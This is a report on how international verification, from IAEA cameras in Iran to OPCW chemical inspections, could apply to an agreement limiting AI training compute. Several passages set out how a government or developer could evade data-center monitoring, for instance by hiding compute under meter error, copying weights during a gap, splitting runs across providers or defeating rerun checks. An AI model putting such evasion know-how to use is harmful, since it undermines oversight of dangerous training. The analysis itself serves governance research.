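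The closest equivalent for chips is a "physical unclonable function", a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences from manufacturing. It might supply the hard-to-copy identifiers that a chip register needs. But Ansari (2026), who reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that researchers have not yet established whether it would be secure and practical for this purpose.

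### Cameras and automatic instruments

IAEA cameras sit in sealed boxes and take pictures at set intervals. The right interval depends on what they guard. If a crew needs an hour to lift a cask of spent fuel out of a storage pond, a picture every ten minutes will catch them several times. The pictures can show that no cask left by that route, but not what was inside a cask that did leave or what happened outside the frame.

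Radiation detectors help with the contents, because spent fuel gives off far more radiation than an empty cask. Flow meters measure how much liquid or gas passes through a pipe. The online enrichment monitor, one of the most elaborate of these instruments, measures both the amount of uranium gas in a pipe and how enriched it is. One sensor counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at a characteristic energy. Others measure the pressure and temperature of the gas, which together give the total amount of uranium present. The enrichment is then:

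enrichment = k × R × T / P

Here R is the number of those gamma rays counted per second from the gas, T the absolute temperature, P the pressure, and k a constant that technicians find by calibrating the instrument. If an operator raised the enrichment from 3.67% to 5% at the same temperature and pressure, R would rise by about 36%. The instrument measures only the gas in the pipe it is attached to, so it can't detect enrichment in another building.

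Someone could fake the data from any of these instruments, so the newer ones sign it. Each device holds a secret number, or key, and uses it to compute a short code from every record. Inspectors check the code with a matching public key, which can verify codes but not produce them. Changing a single pixel in a picture makes the check fail, and numbering the records reveals any that are missing. Encryption is a separate step that stops outsiders from reading the data.

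A valid signature shows that the record came from a device with the right key and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature would still be valid if someone had put a photograph of the room in front of the lens.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

The host of an inspection worries that a foreign camera might contain a hidden transmitter, while the inspectors worry that the host might tamper with it when they are away. Each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment before it goes into use.

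Random selection gets around this problem. The inspectors bring a batch of identical devices, the host picks some at random to take apart, and the inspectors install the others. The host never has sole access to the devices that will be installed, and the inspectors can't predict which ones the host will examine.

Baker and colleagues propose similar precautions for monitoring AI chips. All parties would use the same design, which should be as simple as possible and open for anyone to study. The host would scan the devices, watch their manufacture and take a random sample apart. The inspectors would rely on suppliers they trust and on enclosures that show whether they have been opened, and would examine a random sample of these during visits.

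Taking apart a random sample of sensors protects the inspectors better than the host, because a host that cheats would probably have to alter many sensors to hide a large training run, while a spy might need only one. If 100 of 10,000 sensors contain something they shouldn't, taking apart 230 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one sensor is bad, the chance is about 2%.

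The host would therefore also want to limit what the sensors can transmit, ideally by keeping them off the internet. Baker and colleagues point out that this would also make it harder for the inspectors' government to sabotage a data center by sending a command to many devices at once. Inspectors would get the data more slowly, though, because they would have to come and collect it.

### What the Iran deal monitored

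The 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its program in return for sanctions relief, made the fullest use of monitoring equipment. Unlike ordinary safeguards, it covered both uranium ore and centrifuge parts.

| Stage | What the IAEA monitored |
|---|---|
| Uranium mines and mills | All ore concentrate, until it reached a conversion plant |
| Centrifuge workshops | Production and stocks of rotor tubes and bellows, which are hard to make |
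| Centrifuge stores | Surplus machines |
| Enrichment at Natanz | Enrichment level of the gas, plus daily access for inspectors |
| Heavy water plant | Production and stocks of heavy water, which some reactors that can make plutonium use |
| Suspected sites | Access under the Additional Protocol, which Iran applied provisionally |

To build an enrichment plant without detection, Iran would also have needed a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge workshop. The deal called for monitoring ore for 25 years and centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) explained that most of the IAEA's work under the deal was still routine safeguards. One addition was an annual check on whether Iran was keeping to a long-term plan for centrifuge research.

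At the main Natanz plant, the online enrichment monitor sent its readings to Vienna within hours, according to a policy brief from FDD (2022), a Washington research group critical of the deal. Inspectors had previously depended on laboratory analysis of gas samples.

### How the monitoring ended

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions. Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. On February 23, 2021, Iran ended the extra access and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

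Iran let the IAEA keep its monitoring equipment running. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes how inspectors serviced the devices every three months while the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the nuclear deal, the agency could review them and fill the gap in its knowledge. The recordings also gave Iran something to bargain with. An Iranian envoy said the IAEA would not see them until the deal was restored, according to *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*, a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim.

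The first permanent loss came in June 2021, when an attack hit a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Some of the cameras were damaged and their data was lost. Karimi and Debre report in *Iran’s nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras* that Iran later acknowledged removing cameras from the site, and that its nuclear chief presented this as a response to broken promises by world powers. Iranian officials also suggested that the attackers had used the cameras. Before the IAEA installed replacements that December, it let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera while inspectors watched. By then the agency could not be sure that the workshop had stood idle since the attack.

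A move the following spring went better because the machines were sealed while no camera could watch them. Iran told the IAEA on April 4, 2022, that it had transferred the machines from Karaj to Natanz, and inspectors confirmed the same day that the machines weren't running. According to the envoy quoted by Tasnim, inspectors finished installing cameras at the new workshop on April 12 and only then removed the seals. Production started the next day.

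In June 2022, the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran. Iran responded by having 27 cameras removed, along with the enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow meter at the heavy water plant. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said this was "basically all" the extra equipment, according to BusinessLIVE's *IAEA warns of ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear deal as Iran removes cameras* (2022). The cameras required under ordinary safeguards stayed in place.

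Ordinary safeguards broke down three years later. On June 12, 2025, the day the board found Iran in noncompliance, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. The IAEA pulled out its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

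The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran ended that agreement on November 20, the day the board passed another resolution. By February 2026, the agency had seen regular traffic in satellite pictures of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It had asked to go in, and Iran had refused. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Inspectors have since returned only to the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr, in June and September.

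### Why the agency cannot simply switch the cameras back on

A camera that comes back on shows what is happening from that moment. It can't show what a workshop made while it was off.

Suppose inspectors count 1,000 centrifuge rotors at a workshop that can make up to 100 a month, and the cameras are then off for a year. When the inspectors return, the owner declares 1,500 rotors and shows them all. The count matches the declaration, but the workshop could have raised the total to 2,200, so as many as 700 rotors might be somewhere else. Iran connects its newer centrifuges in groups of about 170, so 700 rotors would be enough for four groups.

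Inspectors could narrow that range by checking purchases of raw material, examining the machines for wear and questioning the staff, but they would still have only an estimate. In June 2022, the IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's figures if Iran put the equipment back within three to four weeks, presumably because Iran could have made only a limited amount in that time. Iran did not. By September 2025, the IAEA (2025) had concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore".

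This makes a new deal harder to reach and to verify. If negotiators agree on a limit on centrifuges, nobody outside Iran can say how many Iran has to give up. In remarks quoted by Crisis Group, Grossi warned that no one can enter an agreement "without knowing what your baseline is".

A gap in monitoring does less damage when inspectors know how large a stock was and it can't have grown. Just before the 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The stock contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. If Iran showed inspectors the whole amount, they could weigh it, measure its enrichment and largely account for it. They would still have to establish that no plant had enriched more since. Seventeen months after the attacks, inspectors had not seen the stock, although the agency's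 traditional goal for this kind of material was to detect a diversion within one month.

Such a gap can last for years. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009, and outsiders have since had to follow its nuclear program through satellite pictures, airborne particles and seismic data, according to NDTV's *How the world's nuclear watchdog monitors facilities around the world*.

### The argument over access to Iran

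Iran blames the loss of monitoring on the countries that attacked it. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it complained of public threats by the US president to strike its nuclear sites again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and asked for assurances that the IAEA would keep its data confidential. Iran has some reason for concern, because an inspection report that located its surviving uranium would help anyone planning to bomb it.

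Western governments say that Iran is using the attacks as an excuse. In September 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained that Iran had told the IAEA nothing about the state of any declared facility and had not given the exact location of the new plant at Isfahan. In their joint statement, published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accept that safety concerns had affected inspections but argue that no technical or safety reason now prevents them. The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

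The dates support part of each side's case. The United States left the deal almost three years before Iran cut back the extra monitoring. But Iran removed the cameras three years before the 2025 strikes, so the strikes can't explain the missing record of centrifuge production. A separate agreement also requires Iran to accept ordinary safeguards, and the IAEA insists Iran cannot suspend it.

The two sides were no closer to agreement when the board met in November 2026. The four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The IAEA had suggested that inspectors return gradually. Ten days after the meeting, Iran's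 nuclear chief ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened sites as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026).

### Devices for data centers

Seals and cameras could serve some of the same purposes in a data center. They would suit chips in storage, or a site shut down under an agreement. A working data center is harder to seal because technicians often have to open the servers. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware faults. Cameras also can't show what a chip is computing.

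Researchers have proposed four kinds of device to record that.

**Network taps** would copy a random sample of the data that passes between servers or chips, so that analysts could check whether the traffic fits the work the owner declared. Taps on the links between servers would miss part of the traffic, and catching all of it would require manufacturers to redesign hardware right next to the chips. A tap is useless on encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

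Power meters would help inspectors look for undeclared computing. In the earlier example, the owner of a 10,000-chip data center declared only about a third of the computing its chips could have done in 90 days. Meters could show whether the chips had been idle for the rest of that time. But if inspectors can estimate the total of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP only to within 5%, the owner could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

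**Sealed server enclosures** would detect attempts to open them. In one design Ansari describes, a separate processor inside the enclosure monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. If someone breaks in, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

With **chip-level logs**, an AI chip would sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used to produce a model. Baker and colleagues expect this method to leave the smallest margin of error, because inspectors wouldn't have to infer the chip's work from outside. But the certificates would have to be accurate even if the chip's owner tried to falsify them, and the chips' security features have a mixed record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in features of this type in its own and AMD's products.

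Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 and Ansari in April 2026, and neither found a device ready to verify a treaty by itself.

| Device | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Suitable taps and ways to analyze the data still need development | Not rated separately; the processor that monitors a chip's traffic needs research |
| Power meters | Can be added to existing sites, but methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete | Usable now to detect large computing loads; recognizing AI work is a near-term prospect |
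| Sealed server enclosures | Tamper-proof versions still need design and manufacture | Need research; high physical security could take several years |
| Chip-level logs | Current and next-generation chips are probably not secure enough | Need research |

Ansari uses "need research" to describe devices that are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that devices that measure computing inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. An agreement that depended on them would have to wait five and a half to eight years.

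Power meters are the closest to being ready but provide the least information. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags will be false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the software is wrong about 5% of each kind. It will find 19 of the training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. The tests also took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who is trying to disguise the work.

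More meters would give better estimates. Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which means millions of devices. One per rack would be much simpler, at about 140 for a 10,000-chip site, but would make it easier to hide work. They therefore see external devices as most useful early in an agreement, while a small amount of undeclared computing is still tolerable. As training methods improve, that amount could produce a more capable model. The parties would also have to agree on how to analyze the data without exposing the owner's secrets.

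### What if the cryptography fails?

Signed camera images, meter readings and chip logs all rely on mathematics that makes a signature practically impossible to forge. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reported new weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could also break the signature methods most widely used today. The US standards agency NIST has published newer standards designed to withstand such machines.

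Treaty equipment has to keep working for a decade or more, so it should probably use those newer standards from the start. Its cryptography should also be replaceable. Ansari notes that if an algorithm built into a chip's circuits later becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware. One proposed off-switch for AI chips has this problem because it builds ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm that a large quantum computer could break, into thousands of tiny circuits on each chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate meter or camera would be far cheaper to replace.

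Someone who learns to forge a device's signature can also replace old records with false ones that pass the check. Under an arrangement like Iran's, where the host keeps the recordings for years, inspectors would then depend on the physical seal around the storage. They could reduce the risk by taking away a short digital fingerprint of each batch of data when they service the equipment. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the data, but would no longer match if someone changed the data.

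### What could happen in six months without monitoring?

If a government in a dispute over an AI agreement disconnected the monitors at its 10,000-chip data center and kept inspectors out for six months, the chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time at 40% of full speed. That is enough for six training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, one after another.

The inspectors could restore part of their knowledge quickly. If they find all 10,000 chips and the serial numbers match, they have accounted for the hardware, which is better than the situation with Iran's centrifuges. But they would have no record of what the chips had computed. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. At a gigabyte per second, someone could copy them to a portable drive in a little over half an hour and then erase the originals.

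Uranium that goes missing during a gap in monitoring is still in some physical location, and a state that uses it in one bomb can't use it in another. A model, by contrast, can be copied to many places, and running it doesn't use it up. Inspectors who found and deleted one copy would not know whether others existed.

Ansari thinks equipment for AI should aim for the IAEA's standard, which is to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. That is a realistic goal for an engineer facing a determined government, but it works less well for AI because inspectors may find the evidence only after the model exists. An agreement could treat any long gap in monitoring as a violation in itself, just as nuclear agreements already treat failure to submit to inspection. For the 10,000-chip site, a gap of days or weeks would have to count as long, given how quickly the chips could finish a forbidden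 run.

Another approach is to make the chips slow down when monitoring stops. Under a proposal called offline licensing, each chip would need a new digital license from time to time, and without one its speed would drop to 1% of normal. The data center could then perform only about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in six months. That is below Scher and colleagues' limit for training a new model but above their limit for further training of an existing one.

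Licensing chips this way would require secure hardware that doesn't exist yet, and whoever issued the licenses could shut down another country's data centers. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to approve a shutdown. Baker and colleagues also describe a weaker version in which the owner issues the licenses and the other side can only watch. Iran could protest against the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal by removing cameras while keeping its centrifuges running. A government whose chips depended on foreign licenses would lose that option, so it would probably refuse them.

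## How are commercial chemical plants inspected, and would it work for AI companies?

An AI agreement would mostly cover privately owned equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches further into private business than any other arms control treaty. Since 1997 it has let international inspectors into ordinary factories that make plastics, pesticides and medicines, most of which have never been involved with weapons. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states.

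### A ban on purposes and a list for inspectors

The treaty bans chemicals by purpose, because some chemicals that can kill also have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount that fit that use. This rule, the "general purpose criterion", also covers chemicals invented after the treaty was written. The draft text from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, defines a chemical as toxic by its effect on living things, whatever its origin.

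The criterion came up again in February 2026, when five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not on any of the treaty's lists. The OPCW's director-general replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people is prohibited, whether the chemical is natural or synthetic.

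Inspectors can't investigate the purpose of every chemical, so they work from three lists, called schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) sorts chemicals mainly by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or none, Schedule 2 chemicals have some, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities. A fourth class covers other plants that make organic chemicals.

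| Class | Example | Declared above, per year | Open to routine inspection above | Notice and time on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams, for research and medical facilities | All declared facilities | 24 hours after the first visit; length set by agreement |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times those amounts | 48 hours; up to 96 hours |
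| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; up to 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; up to 24 hours |

Plants in the last row may never have made a listed chemical. Governments declare them because they could make chemical weapons or the ingredients for them, as the US government's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain. The lower limit applies to chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because nerve agents and mustard gas contain at least one of them.

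### What happens on a routine inspection

As under nuclear safeguards, a national authority in each member state deals with both the companies and the inspectors. Britain's authority, the UKNA, collects information from about 350 organizations a year, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. British law requires companies and universities to provide this information and to admit inspectors, and anyone making or keeping certain very toxic chemicals needs a license.

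The authority sends the OPCW a declaration every year. For one of the "other" plants, the declaration lists the site's owner, address and main activities, but gives output only in broad ranges such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared facilities or activities for 2023, and 77% of those states had met the deadline, according to OPCW (2025).

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the treaty's rules for these plants. The OPCW chooses sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. No site gets more than two such visits a year. Each state's yearly total, which also counts visits to Schedule 3 sites, is capped at three plus 5% of its declared sites in the two classes, or at 20 if that is lower. A state with 100 sites can therefore receive at most eight visits a year, and a state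 with 1,000 can receive at most 20.

The OPCW notifies the government at least 120 hours before its inspectors reach a site. Schedule 1 and 2 sites normally have a facility agreement, which settles in advance where the inspectors may go and what they may do. Other plants have one only if their government asks for it.

In 2024, a visit to one of the other plants took an average of about 8.3 inspector-days, compared with 18 for a Schedule 2 site, according to figures in the OPCW's annual report (2025). Some of that time presumably goes to travel and paperwork, so the team on site during the 24 hours is probably only a few people.

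Inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. They can read the plant's records only if the government agrees that this would help. They can also take samples and analyze them on site, usually with a machine that separates a mixture and identifies each chemical from the weights of its fragments. Software compares the results with a library of relevant chemicals. If doubts remain, a sample can go to an outside laboratory, but only with the government's consent. The team gives its hosts written preliminary findings before it leaves, and the government can comment on the final report.

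### One visit in 25 years

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at that rate the average plant would be inspected about once every 25 years. Riskier sites are inspected more often. The roughly 200 Schedule 2 sites received 49 of the visits, so each might be inspected every four years. The other organic plants, which number more than 4,000, received 130 visits, or about one per plant every 30 years.

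A misused plant therefore has about a 3% chance of being inspected in any year, and about 26% over a decade. Inspections this rare are weak protection against a single cheater, but they give governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate.

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, according to the Indian delegation's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), which called for a return to that number. Member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in a budget that puts all verification costs for 2026 at €33.2 million (OPCW, 2025). But the director-general warned in March that travel costs and insecurity might prevent the OPCW from completing the 2026 plan.

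### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

Chemical companies helped shape the inspections they would later have to accept. During the negotiations, many governments held trial inspections at working plants. Companies found out which requests would expose trade secrets, and negotiators could adjust the procedures. The British government also consulted its chemical industry intensively before the treaty took effect, according to DESNZ, the ministry that now houses the national authority. The resulting limits on time, records and samples protect companies but make the inspectors' work harder.

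Companies also had a trade reason to support the treaty, because members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it. In 1997 the main American chemical trade association warned that staying out could cost the industry about $600 million a year in exports. The US Senate approved the treaty that April, five days before it took effect.

AI negotiators could copy both incentives. Companies could host trial inspections now, and Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs for their proposed verification methods. Members could also refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, which would be a strong incentive to join because so few companies make the chips.

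But the chemical industry gave up very little. Schedule 1 chemicals had almost no commercial market, and companies were glad to distance themselves from the suppliers who had sold Iraq ingredients for mustard gas. Some AI executives now call for restraint, but their companies would have far more to lose than the chemical companies did, because a limit on training would restrict the AI industry's most valuable product.

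### What the chemical inspections missed

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. In January 2016, the OPCW verified that the declared stockpile was gone, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained much better access. They concluded that Syria had deliberately left many important parts of its program out of the declaration, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

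By March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had identified in Syria's declarations were still unresolved, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the program. In January inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, but learned that they had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Relations have improved since. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

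Random visits to commercial plants were never likely to expose a military program like Syria's. The treaty lets members request an inspection of a suspected hidden site, but no member has ever done so.

The Novichok nerve agents exposed a gap in the schedules. Soviet chemists developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and one of the chemists revealed the program in 1992, but negotiators left the agents off the schedules. In March 2018 attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Members voted in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. The general purpose criterion had already banned these agents as weapons. But until 2020 a laboratory making a few kilograms of one did not have to declare it, because the agents were not on Schedule 1 and the amount was far too small to require a declaration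 under the rules for other plants.

Many chemical plants make one product after another in the same equipment, so a pesticide plant might be able to make an ingredient for a nerve agent between inspections. This is somewhat harder to hide because switching products takes time and can leave traces in pipes and waste, but five days' notice of an inspection gives a cheater a chance to clean up.

### A tiered scheme for AI

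An AI agreement on the chemical model would put the heaviest duties on the riskiest sites. Scher and colleagues use tiers for training runs. This example uses them for sites, with thresholds that are only illustrative:

| Tier | Sites covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any site used for a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Approval before the run, continuous monitoring, a detailed facility agreement |
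| Middle | Other sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents | Monthly declarations, monitoring devices, several visits a year |
| Low | Sites with 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents | Yearly declarations, random visits |
| Exempt | Smaller sites | None |

The lower tiers depend on what a data center could do, as do the rules for chemical plants that have never made a listed chemical. Tiers based only on the previous year's activity would react too slowly. Governments have 90 days after the end of each year to update their lists of those chemical plants. On that schedule, a 10,000-chip data center could begin a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in early January and finish it in about 29 days, 14 months before the report was due.

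The national authority is probably the part of the chemical system that would transfer best to AI, because it depends on governments' legal power over companies rather than on new technology. The EU already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US order, since revoked, required reports on large training runs and computing clusters. Ansari points out that these rules rely on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

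A national authority could also detect a training run split among several cloud companies, which no single company could see in full. At 40% of full speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million hours of H100 time. A customer who divided the work among five companies would use only 1.4 million hours at each. If all five reported large customers to the same authority, it could add up the hours. A customer who used companies in five countries would escape detection unless the countries' authorities shared their data. An authority might also be lenient with its own country's companies, so international inspectors would still need to check its work.

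### Would random visits catch anything?

There may be about 1,000 large data centers in the world, so 200 visits a year would reach each one every five years on average, much more often than chemical plants are inspected. But at that rate, the chance that a randomly timed visit would fall within a particular 29-day training run is only about 1.6%. Raising it to 90% would take about 29 visits a year to each site, or 29,000 in total, which is ten times as many inspections as the IAEA makes. Even then, with five days' notice the operator could stop the run and load something harmless.

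Data centers can change their work from one hour to the next, so inspectors would mainly use random visits to check monitoring equipment and records. They could also check a sample of the training, much as they take chemical samples at a plant. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could pick two successive copies at random, start from the earlier one, and repeat that stretch of training with the declared code and data on computers that both sides trust. If the result matches the later copy, the declaration is probably true for that stretch. Baker and colleagues include partial reruns like this among their methods, but researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to defeat this check.

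A successful rerun would confirm how a developer made a model but not whether the model is dangerous. Sarin is equally poisonous in every laboratory, and a machine can recognize it from a tiny sample by checking a library of known chemicals. No comparable library exists for dangerous models. Users may also find new abilities after a developer has tested a model, by giving it better instructions or tools. The model could then belong in a higher tier without any change to its weights.

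The general purpose criterion could help with this, but it would need rewriting because the owner's purpose matters less for a model that can help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack. An agreement could instead ban developers from exceeding an agreed level of ability by any method, and use FLOP only to decide who must report. A developer who exceeded that level using less compute would still violate the agreement, though the parties would have to agree on a test to prove it.

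### Updating the schedules at the speed of AI

The chemical treaty has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, the executive council then has 90 days to consider it, and member states have another 90 days to object. An approved change takes effect 180 days later, so the whole process takes 14 months if nobody objects. The computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold in 14 months.

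*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly and that regulators be free to revise the thresholds quickly. The panel could use a broad set of ability tests to choose the new threshold. For example, if a model matched the previous best score with a quarter of the computing, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴. The EU already lets its executive, the European Commission, update its FLOP threshold without full parliamentary approval.

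Experts disagree even on whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising it keeps the rules focused on the largest developers as training runs grow. Lowering it is meant to hold the level of danger constant as methods improve, so an agreement to prevent dangerous models would need a falling threshold.

Lowering AI thresholds would be much harder on industry than the Novichok amendment, which affected almost no commercial plants because the agents had no peaceful use. Each reduction would bring more businesses under the heavier rules. The United States and China would each want a veto over revisions in case the other used one to hold back its rival's companies, and vetoes could freeze the thresholds. Negotiators could instead let a technical panel lower a threshold immediately for six months, unless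 both governments objected. Both would have to agree before the change became permanent.

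## Can inspectors check a site without learning its secrets?

A government that is keeping its promises may still turn inspectors away, because what they see could help an enemy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control agreements.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and it continued to do so after suspending its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It nearly always blocked them at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs but also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger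 the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman's model sets two requirements for a deal. Monitoring must be good enough that the inspected state would lose by cheating. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, this means:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 60, monitoring must catch at least 44% of such efforts. If G rises to 80, monitoring must catch at least 67%.

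Monitoring must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state still does better by honoring the deal than by attacking or building up its own forces. Otherwise, the inspected state won't accept the monitoring. A deal is possible only when deterring cheating takes no more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

That range shrinks when the weapons are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then need more access. It also shrinks when the sites hold other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, which civilian factories could also build. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would show how low its military stocks had run. A large AI data center is easy to see, as a battleship was, but its chips have many civilian uses, as aircraft factories did.

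### Is secrecy really the obstacle?

Other scholars emphasize domestic politics more. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal because any monitoring strict enough to satisfy them would expose too much. But Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

Another objection is that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons program. Coe and Vaynman answer that enough inspectors in enough places could have proved it, and they point to the US-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. That example is weak support, since the group worked in a country under American occupation.

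Governments can also misjudge the danger of letting inspectors in. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders decided that their military objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Coe and Vaynman study arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but they don't estimate how much of that arming safer inspections would have prevented.

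### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to let inspectors check a site while protecting its secrets. Inspectors make routine visits to declared plants, and Article IX also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not. The host may not refuse the inspection. OPCW inspectors carry it out, and the member that demanded it may send an observer if the host agrees.

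A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council stops it within 12 hours of receiving the request. To stop it, three-quarters of all members, or 31, must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
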